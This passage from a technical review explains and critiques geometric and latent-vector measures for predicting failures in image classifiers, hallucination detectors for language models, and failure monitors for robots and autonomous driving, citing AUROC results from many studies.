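These correlations show that the two statistics measure different things, but they don't involve errors. A separate test of reliability used 170 vision models. If stable models were more robust, their latent vectors would lose less of their usefulness for classification when the images are corrupted. After accounting for usefulness on clean images, the correlation between Shesha and this loss was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, so the more stable models tended to lose more on CIFAR-10.

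Shesha is more relevant to someone who uses only part of a latent vector. *Geometric Stability* also trained simple classifiers on random halves of the coordinates and measured how much their accuracy varied between halves. Among models whose features suited the task equally well, accuracy varied less for those with higher Shesha on five of six datasets. An engineer who shortens latent vectors to save memory on a robot could use Shesha to check whether the choice of coordinates matters.

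### Predicting transfer to new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found a clearer link to performance. They treat the latent vectors of each class as a cloud and measure two properties that matter for separating the clouds. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads. Effective utility, between 0 and 1, falls when the network compresses the clouds more than separating them requires. Together with the clouds' effective radius R, these give the number of random dimensions needed to keep P classes separable at least half the time:

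N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where D is the effective dimension and Ψ the utility. For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11 if D is 10, and about 6 if D is 5. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate. *IdEst* (2026) similarly treats a lower intrinsic dimension as the mark of a more efficient representation, because in theory the error on a fixed amount of data shrinks as the dimension falls.

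Chou and colleagues found the opposite for new classes. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings, then froze each encoder and trained a new final layer on the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 performed very differently on CIFAR-100, and those with a lower effective dimension did worse. Across five designs, they report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to some networks compressing each class too far and so specialising in a few features, which may not help with other classes. A high dimension is a good sign only among networks that have learned the original task, since untrained networks have high dimensions too.

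They also tested 20 published designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The geometric measures correctly predicted which set would do better on other image collections in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while Chou and colleagues give 37% for predictions based on ImageNet accuracy. That comparison overstates the measures' advantage. With only two options, a predictor that is right 37% of the time can be improved by reversing its predictions, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. The measures' seven additional correct predictions all come from a single design, for which they correctly predicted that the newer weights would do better. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence.

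The finding doesn't extend to familiar objects in damaged images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. This matters for a robot that is more likely to encounter fog or dirt on its camera than an entirely new task.

### Differences between training runs

Two models with the same design and data can have different latent spaces. In *Evaluating the Stability of Deep Learning Latent Feature Spaces*, Mabadeje and Pyrcz (2024) trained 500 autoencoders (networks that compress their inputs and rebuild them) on three datasets and found that the latent spaces were unstable from run to run. One way they measured this was to compare which examples lie on the outer edge of the latent space in each run. If examples 1, 4, 7 and 9 are on the edge in one run, and 1, 4, 8 and 10 in another, the runs share two of the six examples that are on the edge in either run, so their Jaccard dissimilarity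 is 4/6, or 0.67.

Rotating or stretching the whole space between runs is harmless, because it changes neither which examples lie on the edge nor the Mahalanobis distance. If the edge examples do change, the examples are arranged differently, and an input that looked typical in one run may look novel in the next. Rainey and colleagues' radar networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, flagged very different shares of the same clean simulations. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to set the monitor's threshold again, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

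### What a system can afford at every step

The costs below assume that the network has already computed the latent vector and the output.

| Measure | Extra work | Practical at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the last layer | One division per class | Yes |
| Size of the latest jump | One subtraction per coordinate | Yes |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Distances to a few thousand stored vectors | Usually |
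| Slope of one score gap | One backward pass | Often |
| Agreement under random changes | One partial or full pass per copy | With few copies |
| Lyapunov exponent | Several forward and backward passes | Only with time to spare |
| Local scaling of a large generator | About 120 backward passes | No |
| Shesha, effective dimension | Latent vectors for a whole dataset | No, once per model |
| Differences between runs | Repeated training | No, once per design |

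The intrinsic dimension takes less computation than you would expect from its formula. Comparing one vector of 4,096 numbers with 2,000 stored vectors takes about eight million multiplications, while a language model with seven billion parameters needs about seven billion to produce one token. The computation for Shesha grows with the square of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are about 500,000 pairs, so 30 splits of two halves each require about 30 million distances, which is manageable for a check that runs once.

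Local scaling takes a lot of computation because a decoder's full Jacobian has a row for every number in the image. Humayun and colleagues reduce the Jacobian to 120 random combinations of its rows, but still list the amount of computation as a main limitation. To steer the generator while it runs, they trained a second network to predict which of five ranges the scaling falls in, and 50,000 training examples were enough to make it useful. A robot could use a second network in the same way for any slow measure, but that network would be least reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

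## What does the geometry reveal in language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, and each of its layers computes a latent vector for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 20-token answer produces 640 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A monitor can select one of them, often the last token's vector at a middle layer, and score it like the latent vector of an image. It can also measure the shape that all the vectors at one layer form. Most researchers use these measures to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the available evidence.

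### Measuring how widely the vectors spread

The hidden score, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures the spread of the token vectors within one answer. Stack the vectors of m tokens as the rows of a matrix H. The Gram matrix G = HHᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of vectors, and the score is

HS = (1/m) log det G = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors. It is also a product with one factor per token, namely the squared distance from that token's vector to the nearest combination of the earlier ones. A high hidden score therefore means that new tokens keep adding directions that the earlier tokens lack. The expectation is that hallucinated text spreads more widely.

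Suppose an answer has two token vectors of length 1. If they are at right angles, the determinant is 1 and the hidden score is 0. If the angle is 30 degrees, the tip of the second vector is 0.5 from the line through the first, so the determinant is 0.5², or 0.25, and the score is ½ ln 0.25, or −0.69.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, compare this score with matrix entropy, which divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get a share qᵢ:

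ME = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The entropy is high when many directions have similar shares. In the example, it is 0.69 when the two vectors are at right angles and 0.25 when they are 30 degrees apart. Doubling the length of both vectors raises the hidden score by 1.39 but leaves the entropy unchanged. But the entropy isn't an average per token, and its maximum, log m, grows with the length of the text.

EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (2024), applies a similar calculation to several answers. The model answers the same question K times, and each answer contributes one latent vector of d numbers. Subtract the average of these vectors from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. The score is

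log det(XXᵀ/d + αI),

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. If ten answers have identical vectors and α is 0.001, the score is 10 × ln 0.001, or about −69, and any disagreement raises it. *INSIDE* argues that latent vectors retain details of meaning that comparisons of words or probabilities lose. But a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a low EigenScore, and the method multiplies the cost of each answer.

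### Five kinds of fault

Yeats and colleagues tested which faults affect such scores. They wrote 400 multiplication questions, 70 about the years of historical events and 80 about how often a word appears in a sequence. Each answer had a fixed form, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then introduced five kinds of fault at three levels of severity and ran the results through Llama 3.1 8B. The model didn't write any of the answers, so its own mistakes may differ from these faults.

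The table gives AUROCs for the most severe level of each fault. At that level, wrong products were off by 100 to 999, and conflicting answers were four versions of the sentence with different numbers, only the last of which was right. The attention score measures how much weight each token gives to itself when the model combines information from the text so far.

| Fault | Subjects | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
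|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number | All three | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Lack of confidence | All three | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | All three | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Conflicting answers | All three | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
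| Answer cut short | All three | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

These are the best results from any layer, so they are somewhat optimistic. For wrong numbers, the best layers were near the output for multiplication but near the middle for history. The row for lack of confidence is also hard to interpret, because its most severe level inserts the word "not", which turns a correct answer into a false statement.

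The hidden score separates conflicting answers from correct ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.03 because the conflicting answers score lower, not higher. Wrong numbers raise the score, so a monitor would flag answers above some threshold, and it would then approve nearly every answer that contradicts itself. Reversing the rule would catch those answers but miss the wrong numbers. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores could catch both kinds of error, but only if the monitor had the normal range for each subject.

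Length probably explains much of this pattern. In four near-copies of a sentence, the earlier vectors can nearly reproduce many of the later ones, which lowers the average contribution per token. But matrix entropy tends to rise with length. Cutting an answer short has the opposite effects. In multiplication, the hidden score detected shortened answers with an AUROC of 0.99 and matrix entropy with 0.00. Because the multiplication answers have nearly the same form, counting tokens would probably have worked just as well.

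### Comparing an answer with altered copies

The hidden score's AUROC drops from 0.92 in multiplication to 0.57 across all subjects, partly because the score works poorly in the other two subjects and partly because typical scores differ between subjects. Suppose right answers score 10 and wrong answers 11 in multiplication, while right answers score 20 and wrong answers 21 in history. The AUROC is 1 within each subject but 0.75 in an equal mixture of the two, because every wrong multiplication answer scores lower than every right history answer. Yeats and colleagues found that such differences between subjects were much larger than the gap between right and wrong answers.

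Their remedy is to compare each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, compute the score f for all six copies, and find the copies' mean μ and standard deviation σ. The normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ.

If the six altered copies of "2438" have a mean score of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the original scores 4.9, the original's normalised score is −3. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, whatever scores are typical for the subject. On the smallest errors, with all subjects combined, normalising raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96. Across the three scores, AUROC rose by 34 to 40 percentage points.

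This is strong evidence that the vectors contain information about the error, which differences between subjects had hidden. But the method requires six more passes through the model and a way to generate plausible alternatives, which is easy for a number but harder for a paragraph. In the counting questions, the smallest errors were always off by one, so one of the copies always contained the right answer, as in a multiple-choice test. The probabilities the model assigns to the candidate numbers might work just as well, but Yeats and colleagues did not compare the two.

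### Counting strong directions

Hallucinations in ordinary text are harder to detect than wrong numbers in a fixed sentence. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) counts how many directions remain strong in the token vectors of a text. The D-Score is the number of singular values σᵢ of the token-vector matrix H for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a chosen tolerance. For singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and τ = 4, the D-Score is 3.

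The idea is that when a text conflicts with what a model has learned, the model's latent vectors also contain traces of the conflicting information. Raimondi and colleagues prove that if these traces add q sufficiently strong directions at right angles to the existing ones, the D-Score rises by at least q. This shows how a conflict could raise the score, but it does not show that hallucinations produce such directions.

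On FAVA, a collection of texts with labelled factual errors, the D-Score reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on three models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the hidden score. On summaries from RAGTruth, which tests whether a text agrees with its source, the D-Score reached 0.57 to 0.62 and the hidden score 0.52 to 0.55. These results again use the best layer for each model. Text length could also contribute to the results, because longer texts have room for more directions and more errors. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this but did not compare texts of equal length.

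They also kept only the hallucinations that the model identified when asked directly. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the D-Score's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73. The increase supports the idea that the score depends on the model's knowledge. But it also makes the score less useful in practice, because asking the model directly would already have caught every hallucination in that subset.

### Distance from answerable questions

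A system could save time by detecting problems before the model writes anything. In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) averages a prompt's token vectors at the last layer and measures the cosine distance between that average and the average for a set of answerable prompts. Du tested this novelty score on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using matched pairs such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and the same question about "the largest prime number".

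| Type of prompt | Pairs | Distance score | Disagreement among five answers | Refusal words in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.00–0.47 | 0.55–0.75 |

Disagreement between repeated answers did badly because the models often made up the same answer every time. The distance score did better than both alternatives in mathematics, but none of the differences for factual questions was statistically significant. For example, asking for the capital of France in 2050 instead of today hardly changed the distance. In code, the difference was significant for only one of the three models.

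The AUROCs are also too favourable because the average includes the answerable prompts being tested. Each of the ten prompts makes up a tenth of the average and pulls it towards itself. Du's significance test accounts for this, but the AUROCs don't. The factual result is therefore little evidence of a signal, although ten pairs are too few to rule out a weak one.

Even in mathematics, the distance may partly reflect unusual wording. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable questions were closer to the average factual question than to the average mathematical one. The gap between answerable and unanswerable prompts was largest at layers 2 to 5, before most of the model's processing. Du proposes that the model detects a contradiction in the question, but acknowledges that the phrases may simply be rare. Du therefore recommends controlling for how predictable each prompt is.

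Models can also behave differently at the same distance. Two questions, about the prime after the largest prime and the value of π for a square, had the largest distances in both Llama and Qwen. Qwen correctly responded that the questions had no answer, while Llama gave made-up answers.

### Learning a direction from labelled answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes to separate right answers from wrong ones on nine models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave each model both the right and the wrong answers to read. At the best layer, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 on held-out questions.

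On three of these models, Cho and colleagues also tried scores that need no labels. The best, the length of the latent vector, reached 0.62 on Mistral 7B, while a comparable probe reached 0.89. Local intrinsic dimension, which had worked fairly well on Llama 2's own answers, reached at most 0.59.

The vectors of right and wrong answers form two overlapping clouds with similar shapes and different centres. Checking which centre an answer's vector is closer to therefore works about as well as training a classifier, and curved boundaries don't help. The useful information lies in three to eight directions, which Cho and colleagues chose using the labels. For GPT-2, using 32 directions instead of 3 lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.62. This helps explain why scores computed without labels do so badly, since irrelevant directions outweigh the useful ones, as they did in image classifiers.

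In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports even higher results for linear probes, from 0.904 to 1.000 across three models and four datasets, compared with 0.433 to 0.529 for EigenScore. Aiersilan points out that this comparison puts EigenScore at a structural disadvantage. The probe scores each answer supplied by the dataset, while EigenScore is computed from ten new answers to the question. When a dataset pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, EigenScore therefore can't distinguish them better than chance.

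The near-perfect probe results also call for caution. Aiersilan split the data by label, not by question, so the right answer to a question could be in the training set and the wrong answer in the test set. On HaluEval, whose wrong answers come from a language model, the probes scored at least 0.997. Cho and colleagues found that a probe on the tiny GPT-2 scored 0.977 on HaluEval but only 0.579 on science questions. The background knowledge supplied with HaluEval's questions helps, but a gap this large suggests the probe may detect the style of the wrong answers.

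The best layer to probe also varies. For Aiersilan's probes, it was usually in the middle of Llama and Mistral but later in Qwen. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) choose a layer without labels. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer and take the layer at the first peak, ignoring small bumps on the way up. A supervised probe at that layer did better on average than one at the last layer. Reading the vector at the end of the answer's first sentence, before the model starts to repeat itself or drift, improved the results further.

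### Standings on models' own answers

A monitor has to judge the answers that its own model writes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors in this setting, using 17 datasets and four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model labels the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Detector | What it uses | Questions | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
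|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Latent vectors and labelled errors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MIND | Latent vectors, unsupervised training | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its answer | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between several answers | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
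| EigenScore | Latent vectors of several answers | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| HaloScope | Latent vectors of unlabelled answers | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The trained classifiers SAPLMA and MIND clearly outperform the other methods on question answering and tool use. On mathematics and code, asking the model to judge its own answer works about as well and requires no training. EigenScore does better than in Aiersilan's test, as we would expect, because here the tested answers come from the same model as the samples. It still does worse than perplexity on question answering, even though perplexity requires only one answer.

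Access to latent vectors doesn't guarantee a better detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use latent vectors or other internal signals average 0.659, compared with 0.665 for those that use only output probabilities. The weaker detectors may also do worse in practice than these figures suggest. None of the more than 500 main results is below 0.5, although 16 are below 0.51. If the direction of every score had been fixed in advance, some results should have fallen just below 0.5. This suggests that the direction was chosen after the results were known, which isn't possible for a working monitor.

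A fair test of whether latent vectors add predictive value must also compare them with a strong predictor that uses only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be correct from its first 48 tokens, in cases where the model hasn't yet stated a result. A probe on the latent vectors had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and those tokens. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the simple classifier did, and across questions the probe did not outperform every such text-based model. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives the answer "Mostly Not" in its full title.

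### Does the signal carry over to new topics?

SAPLMA's results in the table come from training and testing on the same dataset. Cho and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA probes, without retraining, on three other sets of factual and common-sense questions. On the new sets, average AUROC fell from 0.88–0.92 to 0.63–0.69 for three newer models, and was 0.51–0.56 for the GPT-2 models. On HaluEval it was 0.18–0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval reached at least 0.977. The TruthfulQA probes found a real difference in HaluEval but mostly ranked answers in the wrong order, as the hidden score did with conflicting answers.

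Restricting the probe to five directions may help. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that this raised the AUROC on science questions from 0.50 to 0.64 for Qwen2 7B. However, elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the same model and dataset without mentioning the restriction, so the gain is uncertain.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why a probe trained on one dataset can fail on another. The direction from the average right answer to the average wrong one differs between datasets, and the cosine of the angle between these directions is only about 0.12. If the vectors of right and wrong answers follow round bell curves with the same spread, and a probe along the correct direction has an AUROC of 0.90, then a probe at that angle to it would capture only 12% of the distance between the curves' centres and have an AUROC of 0.56. The paper recommends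 retraining the probe with a modest number of examples from the new domain.

How well probes transfer to new datasets varies greatly between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe's accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. On new datasets, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, while the probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than the baseline on average. Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will endorse its own answer. A probe trained on a test of logical inference had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.587 on the logical inference test.

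Longer reasoning has the same problem. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes a detector that uses the path of an argument's latent vectors to find the first wrong step. It beat other methods on familiar data but was close to guessing on new models and datasets. Another version transferred well, but computing its features requires knowing which steps are wrong, so it can't serve as a monitor.

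Topic and task form account for most of a latent vector's position and much of its distance from a reference set. In Du's experiment, questions about mathematics, facts and code formed separate clusters, whether or not the questions had answers. The raw hidden score also depends on subject and length. The best evidence of a signal about error comes from comparisons that hold the topic fixed. Scores separate right from wrong copies of an answer even when the copies differ only in a number. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also found a signal in the latent vectors when comparing two answers to the same question. Part of this error signal is shared between topics, at least in some models, but a monitor for a new topic generally needs either labelled examples from that topic or several candidate answers to compare.

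## Do internal signals predict failure in robots and vehicles better than outputs do?

Latent vectors predict many failures of robots and driving systems, but outputs often predict them at least as well. The strictest comparison so far covers two driving networks. In both, a monitor without latent vectors did better than one that used only latent vectors, and combining the two gave no measurable improvement. Most reports of a large advantage for latent vectors come from comparisons in which only the latent monitor learned from examples of failure.

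Most of the robot evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", into robot motion. Their developers start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, while newer VLAs, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, output a plan of many movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, takes new images and plans again, so successive plans overlap.

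Besides latent vectors, a monitor for a VLA can therefore check how large the planned movements are, whether a new plan agrees with the previous one, or how much several plans for the same image differ. It can also use the robot's position and the time elapsed.

### A probe trained on failed attempts

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that VLAs succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. Their monitor, SAFE, is a supervised probe on the VLA's last-layer latent vectors. They trained it on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, labelling each attempt only by its final outcome. One version, SAFE-MLP, gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Another, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small network with a memory of earlier steps. Both take less than a millisecond per step.

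The table gives AUROCs on simulated tasks that the probe was not trained on. The distance score compares a latent vector with its nearest neighbours from successful and failed attempts, so it uses failure labels too. The output score measures how much ten sampled actions differ from one another.

| VLA and simulator | SAFE-MLP | Latent distance | Spread of sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
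| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.745 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.679 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.708 |

SAFE-MLP had the best average, but an output score beat it in two of the four settings. For π0-FAST, the best score was 0.853, achieved by STAC, which samples ten plans at each step and measures how much they disagree with the previous ones. Sampling ten plans makes π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower, which is a good reason to prefer a probe. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, SAFE-MLP also came first, ahead of a nearest-neighbour distance.

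The output scores weren't trained on failed attempts, so these results don't show that latent vectors contain more information about failure than outputs do. Duration may also help SAFE-MLP. Its running total tends to be higher for longer attempts, so if failed attempts run to the time limit while successful ones end early, part of the AUROC comes from duration.

### Latent distance and changes of plan

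*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs no failed attempts. The monitor raises an alarm if either a latent score or an output score exceeds its threshold.

The latent score is the squared Mahalanobis distance between a last-layer latent vector and those from the training data. The VLA computes one such vector for each movement in its plan, so the monitor keeps a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the plan and uses the largest distance as the score. The VLAs in this study generate a plan by refining random noise, so their latent vectors would vary with the noise even if the image stayed the same. To prevent this, the monitor uses the same noise every time it computes the distance.

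The output score measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Suppose the last plan would move the hand to 10, 11 and 12 cm over the next three steps, and the new plan would move it to 10, 9 and 8 cm. The monitor divides the average gap between the plans, 2 cm, by the range of the new plan, also 2 cm, to get a score of 1. If the new plan covered 20 cm, the same gap would give a score of 0.1, because a small mismatch matters less during a fast movement. The monitor then smooths the score over time, since a robot sometimes changes its plan for a good reason.

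Seligmann and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores the share of attempts that fail, so the figures aren't comparable with AUROCs. The second figure in each cell summarises how late the alarms come, as a fraction of the attempt, with a missed failure counted as 1.

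| VLA, simulated tasks | Plan consistency | Latent distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.18 |
| π0.5 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.47 |

Plan consistency was more accurate for both VLAs, while latent distance gave earlier alarms only for X-VLA. The researchers also ran both VLAs on six real tasks. Plan consistency was more accurate in seven of the twelve model-task pairs, latent distance was more accurate in three, and they tied in two. Plan consistency averaged 0.89, latent distance 0.82, and the two combined 0.86.

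Latent distance and plan consistency catch different failures, which is the reason to combine them. Plan consistency works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. Latent distance tends to do better when the robot keeps repeating the same unsuccessful movement, since its plans then agree. Neither score is likely to detect a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. The combined monitor adds only 1–2% to the VLA's running time.

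### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, also avoid failure data, but they use latent vectors to estimate how much of the task remains. They labelled each step of successful demonstrations with the fraction of time left, then fitted a linear probe to predict that fraction from π0.5's latent vectors. The monitor's score is the probe's estimate minus the fraction that would normally remain. If successful attempts take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100, so an estimate of 80% gives a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind.

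On 600 simulated attempts, this score separated failed attempts from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. SAFE-MLP, which also trained on 300 failed attempts, reached 0.930. The better of two output scores, based on the spread of sampled actions, reached 0.793. On tasks left out of training, this score reached 0.900, SAFE-MLP 0.896 and the output score 0.843. The AUROC of a score based on a learned density of latent vectors fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on these tasks, which makes sense because a new task can produce unfamiliar latent vectors even when the robot performs it well.

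The progress score would rise with time even if the probe gave the same estimate at every step, so any attempt that ran long enough would set off the alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their monitor with one that uses only elapsed time, so it is unclear how much the latent vectors contribute. They did test probes on other networks. A probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which π0.5 was developed, reached 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in the same test. A probe on Robometer, a model trained on robot videos to judge progress, reached only 0.61. Learning to control a robot seems to help, but PaliGemma's result suggests that it isn't essential.

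The results on a real robot arm are less consistent. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe in telling failed steps from successful ones, the highest of any method. But the simple mean of the probe's results on the six tasks is 0.72, lower than the 0.76 for the learned density. The probe scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing, but 0.84 when they left that task out of its training. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the results for individual tasks are unreliable. The two output scores did worse than either latent method, with means of 0.59 and 0.46.

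### Latent distance and speed in a lunar descent

A latent score can also track errors indirectly, because both depend on the same simple factor. *On the Geometry of Learned Representations in Event-Based Multi-Modal Egomotion Estimation* (Silvestrini and Ceresoli, 2026) trained a network to estimate a spacecraft's velocity during simulated descents to the Moon. The network used data from motion sensors, a rangefinder and an event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness. The length of the latent vector detected moments of large error with an AUROC of 0.826, and the vector's Mahalanobis distance from the training data did so with an AUROC of 0.811.

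However, the Mahalanobis distance was 2.26 times as large at high speed as at low speed, and a linear function of the latent vector explained 99.6% of the variation in velocity. The distance may therefore partly measure speed. If errors grow with speed, the network's own velocity estimate would provide a similar warning, but Silvestrini and Ceresoli did not test this.

They suggest using the distance to decide when to switch to a slower, more interpretable estimator. They caution that the distance is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. A distance of 20, for example, doesn't correspond to any known error in metres per second or any known chance of a large error. Their evidence comes only from simulated descents similar to the training data.

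### Do latent vectors add anything to the outputs?

An engineer deciding whether to read latent vectors needs to know their incremental value, which is how much they improve a monitor that already has the system's state and outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar measured this for a network that maps lanes and one that plans a car's path in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026). For each network, they tested a novelty score, a supervised probe on latent vectors, a supervised monitor without latent vectors, and a monitor that combined both kinds of input.

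The mapping network, LaneSegNet, predicts the lanes around a car from seven camera images. As an intermediate step, it builds a bird's-eye view, a grid of latent vectors laid out like a map. Advani and colleagues matched the predicted lanes to the true ones and counted a frame as a failure if the average gap between them exceeded half a metre. The table gives results for 4,439 frames from outside the training data.

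| What the monitor uses | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera latent vectors | Novelty score | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view latent vectors | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Camera latent vectors | Supervised probe | 0.753 |
| Bird's-eye-view latent vectors | Supervised probe | 0.773 |
| Both kinds of latent vector | Supervised probe | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Supervised monitor | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of latent vector | Supervised monitor | 0.811 |

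The latent results look less impressive beside those of the monitor that uses only the predicted lanes. That monitor describes the lanes with 167 numbers, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness, and whether any two nearly coincide. A kinked or duplicate lane is a visible sign that something has gone wrong.

Adding the latent vectors lowered the AUROC by 0.014, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.035 to +0.008, so the drop could be due to chance. When Advani and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. They also trained the two monitors separately and combined their final scores, which reduces the risk that hundreds of extra inputs will degrade a good monitor. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to +0.015. These intervals make a large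 gain unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

In practice, the difference was tiny. When the monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.86% of the remaining frames were failures if it didn't use latent vectors and 32.78% if it did.

The planning network, VAD, turns camera images into a path of six points covering the next three seconds. Advani and colleagues compared its paths with those human drivers took in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The latent probe used 512 numbers from the planner. The monitor without latent vectors used 24: twelve for the planned path, nine for the car's own state, and three for the driving command.

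| Failure | Latent vector | State and outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over 2 m, or a collision the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Average error over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

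The conclusion depends on giving the second monitor all the available information. For the first kind of failure, a monitor using only the car's state and command reached an AUROC of 0.753, and one using only the planned path and command reached 0.815. Both scored below the latent probe's 0.844, and only the monitor that combined state, path and command scored above it. If Advani and colleagues had tested only the weaker monitors, they would have concluded that latent vectors were better.

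Novelty scores hardly predicted the planner's failures. For the first kind of failure, the AUROC was 0.500 with camera latent vectors and 0.526 with bird's-eye-view ones, so the planner was about as likely to fail in a typical scene as in an unusual one. Few of the test scenes may have been unfamiliar, because they came from the same collection as the training scenes. The supervised probe's higher AUROC could come from its use of the planner's later latent vectors as well as from the failure labels.

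### Failures that the outputs don't reveal

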